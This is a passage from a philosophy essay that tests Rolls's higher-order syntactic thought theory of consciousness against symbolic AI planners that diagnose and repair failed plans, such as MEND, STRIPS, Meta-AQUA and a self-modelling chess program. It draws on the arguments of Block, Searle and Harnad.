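A worst-case result doesn't rule out repair being faster on many ordinary problems. Maria Fox and colleagues found in 2006 that repair could produce new plans more quickly than starting again, and with fewer changes. They called a new plan's similarity to the old one its "stability". Stability can matter even when it saves no computation, because other people may already be relying on the old plan. If Carl has told a friend to meet him at the flat at six, a repair that keeps that time is better than an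 otherwise equally good plan for the next morning.

Whether a planner repairs a failed plan or makes a new one is separate from whether it diagnoses the failure. A fast planner can discard a failed plan and make another without identifying the step at fault. But if the rock's recorded position is still wrong, the new plan may send the hand to the same place. A robot could avoid this by measuring everything again after each failure, but many of those measurements would be unnecessary. Diagnosis is most useful when checking takes a lot of time or effort and the new plan would rely on the same wrong information as the old one.

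Researchers still disagree about what should count as a repair. A 2025 study compared three algorithms for repairing hierarchical plans, which, like SIPE's, break general tasks into smaller ones. Rewrite has the strictest definition of a repair, and it fails on some benchmark problems that at least one of the others, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, can solve. SHOPFixer does extra computation to detect that a plan will fail before any of its actions has failed. These differences make a simple ranking misleading, since an algorithm may do badly because it rejects changes that another would accept.

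The older systems differ even more widely, both in what they diagnose and in how much contact they had with the world.

| System | How it represents a plan | What it diagnoses | How it repairs the plan | Connection to a world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACKER | A program with notes on the purpose of each step | Steps that undo one another's results | Rewrites the program, for example by reordering steps | Simulated blocks |
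| MEND | A sequence of actions, with a record of those already taken | The action at fault and the type of error | Patches in corrective actions | Designed for a real robot; second version not fully implemented |
| SIPE | Steps at several levels of detail, with their rationale | The parts of the plan that an event affects | Applies six general operations and calls the planner | Receives events as statements; no sensors of its own |
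| CHEF | A recipe adapted from an earlier one | The chain of physical causes behind a bad result | Finds an abstract strategy and applies it to the recipe | Simulated kitchen |
| Remote Agent | A flexible schedule of activities | The component that has failed | Recovers the component's function or makes a new plan | Real spacecraft; simulated faults |

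## The argument stated premise by premise

Hardly anyone would expect a robot running MEND to feel anything while it traced a failed grasp back to a bad measurement. The argument against HOST theory develops this intuition into three claims.

- Sufficiency: any system that meets the theory's conditions feels something.
- Satisfaction: some symbolic planner meets those conditions.
- No feeling: no symbolic planner feels anything.

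These three claims can't all be true. If a planner meets the conditions, then by sufficiency it feels something, which the no-feeling claim denies. Any two are consistent, but anyone who accepts two has to give up the third. The reductio is an argument for giving up sufficiency and keeping the other two. Logic alone doesn't favour that choice, and someone surer of HOST theory than of her opinions about robots could reasonably choose differently.

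The three-part form is a reconstruction, but Rolls comes close to stating sufficiency himself. He writes that the feeling of anything is "the state that is present when a computational module is ..." in syntactic thoughts about its own syntactic thoughts.

### What each rejection costs

Rolls could give up sufficiency by saying that plan correction is only part of what produces feeling. He could still explain why plan correction evolved, since locating the weak step in a plan is useful with or without feeling. But he would lose his main advantage over global workspace theories, because if feeling also requires something he hasn't named, he hasn't fully identified the processing that matters either.

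Someone who rejects the satisfaction premise has to name a condition that planners fail. This is easier than it may look, because a single program must meet all the conditions. PLANEX controlled a real robot but didn't look for the cause of a failure, while MEND looked for causes but was never fully connected to its robot. A critic of plan-correction theories can't combine the two to show that an existing planner meets every condition.

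The critic can still say that somebody could build a planner that meets Rolls's conditions. HOST theory is about any system, so a planner that engineers could build would be as much of a counterexample as one they have built. But her claim that the planner feels nothing then has to cover a machine that nobody has seen. People may be confident that a program from the 1970s felt nothing, but less confident about an improved version with better sensors and a wider range of diagnoses. Each addition she makes to meet Rolls's conditions therefore weakens her grounds for saying that the planner obviously doesn't feel.

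The remaining option is to accept that some planners feel. This conflicts with a strong conviction that has little evidence behind it. Rolls relies on reports of feeling in the human case, but such reports don't help with planners. PLANEX never reported a feeling, but it had no means of doing so. A programmer could make it print "this feels like something" after every repair, and nobody would be persuaded. The claim that no planner feels therefore rests mostly on how absurd the alternative seems, and a defender of HOST theory may answer that unfamiliar minds are bound to seem absurd.

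### Can we conceive of correcting our thoughts without feeling?

The usefulness of plan correction doesn't show that it is sufficient for feeling, so that claim needs separate support. Rolls more or less grants this. He says that the higher-order computations solve the credit assignment problem at their own level, not at the level of subjective experience. He also considers the objection that he has captured what consciousness does but left out what it is like. He agrees that he is appealing to an emergent property here, then asks the reader to think of a human being thinking about her own thoughts. He says it is "very difficult for us to conceive" that this would not feel like something.

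Rolls's appeal is easier to judge from one of his examples, in which he multiplies each number in a list by 2 to the power of its position. Someone tells him that he has made a mistake, so he goes back over his work and tries to correct it. For instance, using numbers that Rolls doesn't give, he might start with 3, 5 and 4 and answer 6, 20 and 24. Going back, he finds that he multiplied the last number by 6 because he worked out 2 times 3 instead of 2 to the power of 3. He says that this is exactly the type of computation that appears in his phenomenal consciousness, and most readers will probably recognise the experience.

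But imagining oneself doing something gives the same result for almost any activity, because it largely means imagining what doing it would be like, which includes feeling from the start. It is just as hard to imagine multiplying 4 by 8 in one's head with no experience, yet a pocket calculator presumably does the multiplication without any.

The person in the example is also awake and has a body, sensations and emotions. If she stopped looking for her mistake and gazed out of the window, she would still feel something. Her case is evidence that a human being who corrects her own thoughts feels, but not that she feels because she corrects them.

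Another difficulty is that a reader who deliberately pictures herself checking her own reasoning is picturing introspection, in which her thought about her own mental state is itself conscious. Higher-order theories hold that thoughts about one's own mental states, called higher-order thoughts, are normally unconscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that theorists need to distinguish the two cases to avoid an infinite regress, because a higher-order thought that had to be conscious would require another thought about it, and so on. Rolls also accepts that higher-order thoughts need not all be conscious. If a system can correct its plans through higher-order thoughts it is unaware of, the reader hasn't imagined that case, and it is much less clear that she would find such a system inconceivable without feeling.

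Rolls has better evidence than this thought experiment, from comparing what people do with and without awareness. A driver deep in conversation can steer for a short distance and afterwards report having been conscious only of the conversation. Mathematicians may have a hunch that a result is correct without being able to say why, but proving it step by step seems to require conscious thought. If people can do many complicated things without awareness, but never reason step by step without it, that is some reason to connect such reasoning with consciousness.

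It is not a strong reason, because the system that Rolls credits with correcting plans also puts decisions into words. We would expect people to report what that system does more readily than what the rest of the brain does, whether or not correction has any special connection with feeling. The contrast may also be less sharp than he needs. A mathematician can surely suspect that the sixth line of a proof is wrong before she can say why, in which case she has located a weak step at least partly without awareness.

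Even a perfect correlation in humans would not show that the same holds for other systems. Rolls first asks what we can conceive about "a human", but a few paragraphs later he generalises, saying that it would be implausible for "a system" doing this type of processing to feel nothing. Functionalism doesn't justify this step, because a planner shares only a small part of a person's functional organisation, and functionalism doesn't settle whether that part is the one that matters. A functionalist therefore has much better grounds for attributing consciousness to Rolls's other example, a computer copy of a whole human brain, than to a planner that corrects its plans.

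Rolls also uses conceivability in the opposite direction. He denies that language is enough for consciousness partly because one can "perfectly well conceive" of a system that follows the rules of language and is not conscious. But most people can just as well conceive of a robot that traces a failed grasp to a bad measurement and feels nothing. If conceivability counts against language, it should also count against plan correction.

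Rolls could reply that anyone who finds the robot easy to conceive of has left something out, such as its understanding of what the plan is for, and he may be right. The appeal sounds more convincing when it is about "thinking about one's own thoughts" than about searching a record of actions for the one that supplied a false position, and Rolls can say that these are different activities. But then plan correction by itself no longer supports the argument, and the defence of sufficiency depends on whatever the robot lacks.

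### A test for extra conditions

A defender of HOST theory is therefore likely to reply by adding a condition or by reading one of Rolls's existing conditions more strictly. This is acceptable in principle, since a theory may need several conditions, but the defender should answer two questions about each added or stricter condition.

1. Can a symbolic planner meet it? If so, the critic only has to choose a different planner, and the argument goes through as before.
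2. If no planner can meet it, does plan correction still explain feeling, or does the new condition do the work?

One way to answer the second question is to consider a system that meets the new condition but never corrects a plan. Suppose the new condition is that the system must have a living brain, which excludes every planner. A newborn baby has a living brain and corrects no plans, and most people are sure that babies feel. If they are right, feeling does not require plan correction, and the living brain explains the feeling instead.

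The test must allow for the possibility that plan correction and a new condition produce feeling only together, just as a petrol fire needs both petrol and oxygen. To show this, a defender needs a case in which the new condition holds without plan correction and there is no feeling. Rolls may think he has such cases, since he suggests that much animal behaviour occurs without feeling, but someone who is confident that dogs feel pain will not accept them. The result of the test can therefore depend on judgements about animals and infants that are as controversial as the judgement about planners.

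Philosophers have put similar questions to other theories of consciousness. One case raised against higher-order theories is a patient who works out with a psychiatrist that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. He now has a thought about his desire, but the desire may still not feel like a conscious one. Higher-order theorists usually respond that the higher-order thought has to arise without inference. This condition would not exclude planners. MEND had direct access to its plan and its record of past actions, so it did not have to infer from the arm's movements that it had a plan to pick up a rock.

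Michael Tye explains consciousness by what experiences represent, but he adds that their content must be "poised" to affect beliefs and desires directly, as hunger immediately produces a desire to eat. What may be the most serious objection to his theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Uriah Kriegel, is that being poised seems to provide most of the explanation, so Tye is arguably not explaining consciousness by representation alone. Kriegel and David Jehle later made a related objection to Peter Carruthers, whose theory requires only that an experience be available to higher-order thought, not that it actually cause one. They argued that he too explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states purely by their functional roles.

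Rolls's grounding condition deserves the same scrutiny, because he says he included it to exclude a computer with one program overseeing another. His motive doesn't make the condition wrong, and he also argues separately that correct reasoning needs grounded symbols. But that argument is about good planning, and he would need another to show that grounding makes such planning felt.

### Earlier arguments of this kind

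In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block makes the best-known argument that a theory of mind is "liberal", meaning that it attributes minds to things that don't have them. He asks the reader to imagine that every person in China has a two-way radio and a few simple instructions, and that together they control an artificial body as a brain would. The system has the functional organisation of a person, at least for an hour or so. Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that it has any mental states, and particularly that there is anything it is like to be it.

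He also describes the opposite fault, which he calls chauvinism. A chauvinist theory denies minds to things that have them, for example by requiring human neurons. Anyone who tightens HOST theory to exclude planners risks making it chauvinist.

Block's discussion of Hilary Putnam provides an example. In the 1960s Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain could be made of parts that were themselves organised in the way that pain requires. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. Block replied with a story about tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveller eats food made of these ships until her whole body consists of them. Her brain works just as before, and it would be very odd to say that she had stopped feeling pain because there were now aliens inside it. Putnam's condition therefore excludes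 a person who feels pain as well as the swarm.

Block's nation copies the whole functional organisation of a person, so anyone who denies that it feels has a problem with functionalism in general. A symbolic planner copies only one activity, correcting plans. A functionalist can deny that the planner feels, because it lacks most of what a mind does, and reject only the theory that correcting plans is enough for feeling. The planner argument is also less fanciful, since people have built symbolic planners but are unlikely to organise the population of China as Block imagined.

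In *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* (1983), Georges Rey described a machine that he thought programmers could largely build with existing techniques. It would draw deductive and inductive conclusions, choose actions according to its beliefs and preferences, receive information through sensors, and have beliefs about its own beliefs. Together, these abilities covered much of what philosophers had proposed as the mark of consciousness. Rey expected most people to still deny that the machine was conscious, but he could find no further condition for consciousness that was not arbitrary.

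He drew a more radical conclusion, that we have reason to doubt whether consciousness, as people ordinarily think of it, exists at all. If it doesn't, HOST theory's conditions aren't sufficient for feeling, because human beings would meet them and not feel anything in the ordinary sense either. Few people will find that easier to believe than that Rolls left something out. The planner argument doesn't need this conclusion, because it is only an argument against HOST theory, and another theory might still explain feeling.

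Korb and Nicholson (2000), two AI researchers at Monash University, raise a related worry in *The essential roles of emotion in cognitive architecture*, a commentary on Rolls's book *The Brain and Emotion*. They welcome his evidence that emotion is an integral part of cognition, but find his account of consciousness less successful. They point out that he gives the manipulation of syntax the central role, whereas the philosopher John Searle holds that "mere" syntax can never amount to consciousness. They also wonder what role remains for emotion.

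Their two points work well together. Computers are best at manipulating symbols, so if syntax is what matters, planners are obvious candidates for feeling. If emotion is also needed, it is less clear how much syntax explains. In his 2020 paper, Rolls gives emotion a definite role, since the goals that anchor human symbols, such as getting food and avoiding pain, are those of the emotional system. He argues that a reasoning system that ignored these goals would produce actions inconsistent with those the emotional system produces. This explains what emotion contributes to an organism that reasons, but not yet whether the organism feels because it corrects its plans or because it has those goals.

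The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a different link between planning and consciousness in the 1980s. He compared the mind to a hierarchy of processors working in parallel, with something like a computer's operating system at the top. In his account, the system becomes aware of itself when this top level uses a model of its own abilities and operations, for instance to plan what to do next. Shakey's planner would not qualify, because its model included the robot's position and available actions but nothing about how STRIPS itself made plans. But a programmer could add a simple description of the planner to that model, and the planner could use it to decide whether to keep searching for a plan or settle for the one it has. If such a self-model were enough for feeling, the same three claims would apply to Johnson-Laird's account, with a slightly more elaborate program as the example.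 However, he was mainly trying to explain self-awareness and the control of action, so the argument applies to his account only if someone extends it to feeling.

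## Whether repairing a plan is a thought about a thought

HOST theory requires thoughts about thoughts. A planner that repairs its plan meets this condition only if the plan is a thought and the repair involves a further thought about it. A sceptic can doubt both, because a plan in a computer's memory may be no more a thought than a recipe in a cookbook, and a program that traces a failed grasp to a bad measurement may be reasoning only about rocks and positions rather than about its plan.

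### The world, the plan and the planner

Carl, who came to feed the cat, has lifted the mat and found no key. He might think any of the following.

- There is no key under the mat.
- The plan failed at its second step, because the landlord was supposed to leave a key.
- I was sure there would be a key because I took it for granted that the landlord reads his post.

When Carl notices that there is no key, he is checking the world. When he connects the missing key to the landlord's step, he is reasoning about the structure of the plan. When he asks why he was so sure, he is reasoning about his own believing and planning, and he may decide to change how he plans, for instance by always asking landlords to confirm.

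PLANEX checked its model of the world against lists of facts that the plan required. MEND and SIPE, like HACKER and CHEF, also reasoned about the structure of a plan, but they could do this without representing themselves as believing anything. MEND came closest to representing itself this way, because it had a category for errors caused by relying on false information. But it used this category to find the action that had supplied the information, and didn't examine how it had planned.

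Rolls's papers give conflicting signs of which activity HOST theory requires. When Rolls explains how a system corrects a plan, he calls the plan "the first- or lower-order thought", so thinking about the plan would already be higher-order. In his example, however, the system concludes that B did not do Y. On its own, that is a thought about B, and it becomes higher-order only because the system identifies B's omission as the point where the plan failed. MEND did something very similar when it identified a bad measurement as the source of a failed grasp.

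Elsewhere Rolls seems to expect more. The first-order system has beliefs such as "Food is available". According to Rolls, the higher-order system then also has "the concept of a thought", which lets it represent this as something it believes. MEND had no such concept. Rolls's wording leaves it unclear whether the concept is a requirement or something a system acquires by processing beliefs in the right way. Rosenthal is clearer on this point. He holds that a person's state is conscious only if she thinks she is in it.

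Requiring the concept of a thought would weaken Rolls's explanation of why higher-order thoughts evolved. He says they evolved to find the weak step in a plan, but MEND could look for a weak step without that concept. Rolls also mentions that thinking about one's own thoughts may help one predict what others will do in a similar situation. That plainly requires the concept, since Anna can't work out that the landlord thinks Carl is coming tomorrow unless she can represent the landlord's thoughts. But this advantage comes from understanding other people, and it would exist even if nobody ever corrected a plan.

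A better reason for requiring the concept is that some failures come from how a planner reasons. Rearranging the steps of the current plan can't correct these failures, and researchers have written programs to deal with them.

### Is a stored plan a thought?

Those programs can have thoughts about thoughts only if they have thoughts. For Rolls, a thought must be "occurrent" (happening now), be about something, and be capable of being true or false. A STRIPS plan comes with predictions that can be false, such as that going through D1 will put the robot in Room 2. Its instructions, such as to push a box through a door, are neither true nor false. Rolls's own plan, in which B will probably do Y if A does X, also consists of predictions.

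The best reason to call the plan a thought is that it functions like one. It is about particular rooms and boxes, STRIPS derives it from other statements about them, and it directs the robot's movements. If one of its predictions is false, the robot makes much the same mistake as a person with the same false belief would.

Rolls's restrictions on animal thought also seem to strengthen the case that the planner has thoughts. Rolls (2004) says that an animal's expectations are not thoughts if they rest only on habits or learned associations with rewards. In his view, having beliefs and desires takes "a flexible, one-off, linguistic processing system that can handle propositions". STRIPS handles propositions and composes new plans from them, so by this standard it has a better claim to thoughts than a rat that has learned to press a lever. However, Rolls says only that such a system is necessary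 for thought, not that it is sufficient.

The best argument against calling the plan a thought is that a recipe is also about particular things, predicts results and directs what someone does, yet it isn't a thought. A cook who crosses out a line of a recipe therefore has a thought about the recipe, but not a thought about a thought. The sceptic can add that thinkers do more than store sentences. A thinker can believe that a door is open, want it to be open, or suppose that it is open to see what would follow, and she treats these attitudes differently.

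STRIPS makes a simple version of these distinctions. It treats the statements in its model as true and its goal as something to make true, and its search works out what would hold after actions the robot hasn't performed. The recipe also does nothing without a cook, whereas Shakey's plan and the programs that use it belong to one system. So calling the plan "only a data structure" doesn't settle much. That describes how a computer holds the plan, just as "only a pattern of firing neurons" would describe how a person holds one, and a functionalist has to ask what the data structure or the firing pattern does.

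A plan therefore fits most of Rolls's definition when a program is using it to direct a robot, but not when it sits unused in a file. Under that definition, a thought must also be about something, and the sceptic may still deny that the symbols mean anything to the robot.

### Programs that reason about their own thinking

Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues (1990) at Northwestern University gave a planner a model of its own planning. They point out that plans can depend on the planner's mind as well as its body. For example, a chemist may put a stopper in a test tube she is heating so that the pop when it flies out reminds her to take the tube off the heat. A robot could rely on this trick only if it knew that loud noises attract its attention and that it would then remember why it had put the stopper there.

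The program learned from its failures at chess. It used rules to detect threats to its pieces, and a novice version looked only for threats its opponent could carry out on the next move. When it found a threat, it formed a plan to block it and queued the plan with a deadline and a priority. On each turn, it carried out the plan with the highest priority. The program also had a description of this whole procedure, written as logical rules.

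Suppose a black pawn forks the program's rook and knight, attacking both at once. The program can save only one, so it moves the rook, which is worth more, and loses the knight, although it had expected to block every threat.

The program stored each expectation with the assumptions that supported it, so it could work backwards from a failed expectation to look for the cause. If the expectation depended on several assumptions all being true, at least one of them must have been false. If any one of them would have been enough, they must all have been false. The program could rule out any assumption it had observed to be true.

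The program could save the knight only on a turn when the plan to move it was in the queue, the deadline had not passed, and no other plan had a higher priority. It could have met these conditions in three ways.

- It could have given the knight's plan a higher priority than the rook's.
- It could have delayed the capture, for example by putting the black king in check.
- It could have put the knight's plan in the queue earlier.

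In this position, only acting earlier would work, and that required detecting the threat earlier. Birnbaum and colleagues stress that a planner with such a model can infer this without a programmer building in the advice.

MEND could not have made this diagnosis. By the time the program noticed the fork, moving the rook was a sensible choice, and rearranging its current plans would not have saved both pieces. The program's mistake was in how it looked for threats. Its diagnosis referred to when it had detected a threat, formed a goal and scheduled a plan, which is close to a person thinking "I didn't notice that in time."

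A planner with a model of itself also has an unusual choice when the model is wrong, because it can change either the model or its own behavior. It can't do this with a false belief about the weight of a rock, which it has to correct. But if it wrongly assumes that it will notice every threat in time, it can correct the assumption or make it true by starting to look further ahead.

The program's self-knowledge was very limited. The published model covers threat detection and scheduling, and the group was still working on a description of how the program formed plans. In a later paper, *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues suggest that this kind of diagnosis could teach a program lessons about planning abstract enough to carry over from one task to another. For example, noticing threats earlier is useful well beyond chess.

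*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) applies a similar idea to reading. It describes Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to explain the events in simple stories. In one example, Lynn hits a ball. If the only explanation the program has stored is that people hit things to hurt them, it may infer that she wants to hurt the ball. The story then gives her actual reason, which is to send the ball to her friend Elvis.

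Meta-AQUA kept a record of its reasoning, including what it had expected and why. After a failure like this, it searched a library of general explanations of why reasoning goes wrong for one that fitted the record. The program might have lacked a piece of knowledge, used a poor strategy, attended to the wrong thing or forgotten something. To represent forgetting, Cox and Ram separated the program's long-term memory from the beliefs it was currently using, so that it could represent an item as present in memory but missing from those beliefs. Rolls's example of a higher-order thought, "there is a belief that food is available", needs no more than this kind of representation.

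The program then set learning goals and planned how to meet them. It treated its learning methods as operators, much as STRIPS treated pushing a box. The order of the steps mattered because if one method deletes weak memories and another strengthens them, running the deletion first destroys memories that the second method would have strengthened. Cox and Ram found that Meta-AQUA did significantly better with learning goals than when it reacted to failures without them, and that using the methods in an arbitrary order could be worse than learning nothing.

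Meta-AQUA is a better candidate than MEND for having higher-order thoughts, but it is less clearly planning to act in the world, because it was explaining somebody else's actions in a story. It may still count as correcting its own thoughts, since Rolls's example of correcting his mental arithmetic doesn't involve acting in the world either. A more serious limit is that its designers had to supply the library of explanations.

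Cox's later architecture, MIDCA, connects this sort of self-diagnosis to action. It runs two cycles. In the first, the system perceives and interprets its surroundings, makes plans and acts. The second takes a record of the first as input, looks for failures, and can set goals for changing how the system reasons. Perlis, Cox and colleagues describe related work on a robot that combines planning with perception, movement and conversation. The robot's reasoning about its own reasoning is "a sort of glue" for getting through difficulties. They present this as work in progress, so it shows more about what they were trying to build than about what a robot had achieved.

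The computer scientist John McCarthy thought robots would need a good deal of this self-knowledge. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) treats a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. For instance, a robot will often have to recognise that its memory doesn't contain the answer to a question and that it must look elsewhere. McCarthy offered only fragments of a logical language for such facts and acknowledged that programs with much introspective consciousness did not yet exist.

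McCarthy was writing about behaviour and did not claim that such a robot would feel anything. He thought that even if philosophers who believe in felt qualities are right, robots probably won't need those qualities to do anything humans do. Rolls, by contrast, finds it hard to conceive of a system that thinks about its own thoughts without feeling. McCarthy had considered in some detail how to build such a system, and he treated feeling as something the design could leave out.

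Given these programs, it is difficult to exclude planners by requiring a concept of thought. MEND's diagnosis qualifies if reasoning about a plan is enough. If the system must also represent its own thinking, the chess program had begun to do so in a limited way in 1990. Each program fails to meet HOST theory's conditions in other ways, but no part of thinking about thoughts seems impossible for a symbolic program.

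### Fixed rules and new repairs

Rolls could reply that all these programs merely apply fixed rules, which he contrasts with correcting a one-off plan. But fixed rules differ in whether they can handle new cases. A car's oil light always gives the same warning about the same fault. Long multiplication follows the same procedure every time, yet a child who has learned it can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

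MEND was partly like the oil light because it used lists of faults and remedies, although it could combine a diagnosis with a search through its past actions. The chess program's diagnosis was more like long multiplication. Its rules for deciding which assumptions were false contained nothing about knights or forks, and it reached its conclusion by applying them to a particular failure. A fixed procedure can therefore produce a repair that the program has never made before and its programmers did not foresee.

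Rolls's comments on trained neural networks suggest that his real objection is to fixed outputs. He complains that the fixed rules these networks follow after training often leave them inflexible and hard to correct quickly. Such a network can't detect and correct a wrong answer on a new occasion. A program with a general method of diagnosis can at least attempt this, so his complaint doesn't apply to it.

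If Rolls means to exclude fixed procedures as well, he has to explain why brains don't follow them. He wrote in 2020 that brains, unlike most computers, are not fully deterministic. A neuron with a given average firing rate fires at almost random times, so the same evidence can lead to different decisions when the options are closely balanced. This noise can also move a person's memory from one idea to a related one, which he considers important for creativity. His emphasis was different in 2004, when he wrote that the brain's machinery must be "relatively deterministic" because it evolved to produce reliable outputs.

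Randomness would not distinguish brains from planners, because a programmer can make a planner choose at random between equally good repairs. Hardly anyone would think that this gave it feelings. Rolls discusses randomness in connection with free will, not as a condition of consciousness. In his account, a random jump only suggests an idea, which the reasoning system must then evaluate. He also introduced higher-order thoughts as a better way to correct a plan than changing it at random.

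A more promising difference is that people can improve their own methods. Someone who keeps blaming the wrong step can learn to look for evidence first. Programs can do some of this too. The chess program could change how it looked for threats, and Meta-AQUA changed the knowledge it used to explain stories, though neither rewrote its procedure for assigning blame. A programmer could let a program revise that procedure too, but the revision would have to follow some further procedure. The same is presumably true of people, who can learn new methods but can't choose the rules by which their brain cells change their connections.

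People can revise far more of their methods than these programs can, as Rolls could point out. But if flexibility is what matters, he has to say how flexible a system must be to be conscious, and he objects to global workspace theories for leaving a similar threshold undefined. Flexibility also comes in degrees, whereas Rolls tends to agree that consciousness is either present or absent.

### When a monitor is too simple

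Rolls thinks that self-monitoring can be too simple to matter much for consciousness. His example is a pair of neural networks in which the second estimates how confident the first one's decision was. In the first network, two groups of neurons compete, one for each option, and the winning group fires more strongly when the evidence supports the choice.

In the second network, a group of neurons representing confidence receives the first network's output. A competing group, representing a lack of confidence, receives a signal from the same source, but capped at 40 spikes per second, which is close to the average. Unusually strong firing in the first network therefore favours the confidence group, while weak firing favours the competing group.

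Rolls observes that people use the word "monitoring" for functions that they think may be related to consciousness, although two fairly simple networks can perform one of them. This is a sensible warning against reading too much into words like "monitor" and "self-correct", and it also applies to planners. PLANEX's monitoring of its own plans sounds less impressive when we describe it as going through a list of facts in reverse order.

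It applies less well to diagnosis. The second network registers that a decision is doubtful, but it doesn't represent the decision as a series of steps or locate a mistake in it. MEND and the chess program do both. Rolls says that HOST processes differ from confidence monitoring in the type of syntactic computation they require. If the two networks are disqualified because they lack this syntax, the same reason doesn't rule out planners, which have it.

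A stronger objection to planners is that they are too simple, since a few pages are enough to explain how MEND or the chess program finds a fault. But this objection also counts against HOST theory. Rolls has helped to develop a model of how the brain might handle syntax, in which linked networks represent the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence. If neuroscientists extend such a model until it can correct a whole plan, that process may also turn out to consist of simple parts. Unless Rolls would then accept that the process has little to do with consciousness, he can't dismiss a planner's diagnosis merely because we understand how it works.

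## Whether grounding in the world excludes planners

Even a planner that reasons about its own reasoning might manipulate symbols that mean nothing to it. Rolls therefore requires the symbols to be grounded, meaning that they refer to events in the world. He intends this requirement to exclude a computer on which one program merely checks another. The first-order program must act on the world and receive input about the results, and the higher-order system must understand what the first-order system is trying to do there. In 2020, in what he calls his main answer, he says that genes anchor the system's symbols by specifying goals such as getting food and avoiding pain. He doesn't say whether this point applies to every possible system or only explains how grounding works in living things.

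The rock-collecting robot that MEND was designed to control is a good test case, if we imagine that engineers had finished connecting the two.

### Acting on the world and seeing the results

This robot meets the first demand. Its program moves a real arm using symbols for the rock and the hand, and its sensors report what happened. Shakey and Remote Agent also met the demand, although the faults Remote Agent diagnosed were simulated. HACKER and CHEF don't meet it, because HACKER's blocks and CHEF's kitchen existed only inside a computer.

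But suppose an engineer unplugs the robot's cameras and arm while it is working and connects the program to a simulator that sends exactly the signals they would have sent. The computation continues unchanged. If the first demand concerns what the program is connected to at the moment, any feeling the robot had would stop when the engineer swapped the cables. That is hard to reconcile with Rolls's view that feeling comes with a kind of computation. It is also hard to reconcile with dreams, because someone may dream that she is locked out and work out which step of her plan failed. Her dream feels like something even though she isn't acting on a door or receiving input from one.

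Rolls could reply that the dreamer's thoughts are about doors because she has dealt with doors. On this reading, the demand concerns how a system's symbols came to refer to things, which seems more sensible. It still excludes CHEF, which never had any contact with the beef and broccoli its symbols stand for. But it doesn't exclude the robot, even if the engineer moves it to a simulator after it has spent a year picking up rocks.

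### Understanding what a plan is for

The second demand depends on what Rolls means by "understood". He might mean that the system can tell a plan's goal apart from the movements that lead to it, and can work out what each step contributes. The robot can do this to some extent. If its fingers close on nothing, it registers a failure even though the arm completed every movement. It can also work out that the first step mattered because it supplied the rock's position.

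The robot doesn't know why anyone would want the rock, but Rolls requires only that the higher-order system understand what the first-order system is trying to do. A new employee who has to move twenty boxes to another room may not know the reason either, but she can still notice that one is missing and go back for it.

One could object that the employee knows what boxes are, while the robot has only a label with a position and a few other facts attached. If a programmer replaced the symbol ROCK with X47 throughout, the program would run as before. On this view, real understanding involves grasping what the symbols mean, and the robot doesn't grasp anything.

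This stricter reading creates a problem for Rolls. If grasping a meaning is itself a conscious experience, he is explaining feeling by something that already includes feeling. If it can happen unconsciously, he needs to say what it involves beyond the abilities the robot has. He comes nearest to doing so in 2004, when he says that his view may be close to one on which thoughts are grounded by how they function in "belief-desire psychology". On that view, a belief gets its meaning partly from how it combines with desires to produce action. The robot has a simple version of this, since its record of the rock's position combines with its goal to determine where the arm reaches. Rolls's remark therefore favours the modest reading, whose requirements the robot meets.

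### Searle inside the robot

John Searle would say that the robot understands nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. One of his targets was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

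Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some of the symbols to others. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions about a story, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer following the same rules would do, but he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't either.

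Some researchers replied that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first points out that these researchers concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, because they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines putting the room inside the robot, with himself still in it. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and still understands only the rules.

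The same story works for a planner. Imagine a woman inside the rock-collecting robot who carries out MEND's program by hand. She receives a string of symbols that doesn't match the one in her table, so she follows the rules back through a list of earlier entries, marks the first one, and copies out a new string. The robot's hand then measures the rock's position again and picks up the rock. The woman has found the faulty step in a plan without knowing that there was a plan or a rock.

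One response is that she is only part of the robot, and that the whole robot might understand what she doesn't. Searle answers the same response to his original room by saying that the person could memorise all the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This answer is less convincing for a robot, because the woman can't memorise a camera or an arm, so the parts that connect the symbols to rocks remain outside her. Her ignorance shows that following the program doesn't give understanding to the person who follows it, but it doesn't settle whether the robot understands.

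Searle himself requires a system to have causal powers equal to those of a brain. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might understand things, and he thinks an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could produce a mind. But a planner wouldn't qualify just by running its program, since hardware without those powers could run the same program.

This requirement would exclude planners, but Rolls can't adopt it. Searle applies the same argument to a program that simulates every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, which he compares to a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. If Rolls used this argument against planners, he would have to give up his functionalism, and with it his claim that a computer copy of a human brain would prima facie be conscious.

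### Harnad and the names of things

The psychologist Stevan Harnad agrees with Searle that symbol manipulation alone gives no understanding, but he thinks the right connection to the world could give symbols meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not just for the people who use it. He compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese.

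Harnad thinks many researchers badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to when they assumed that a reasoning program only had to be hooked up to sensors and motors. In his proposal, a system first needs copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, so that it can tell two horses apart. It also needs detectors for the features that distinguish horses from everything else it might confuse them with, so that it can recognise a horse. It can then attach the name "horse" to the detector's output. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, the system can define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it sees.

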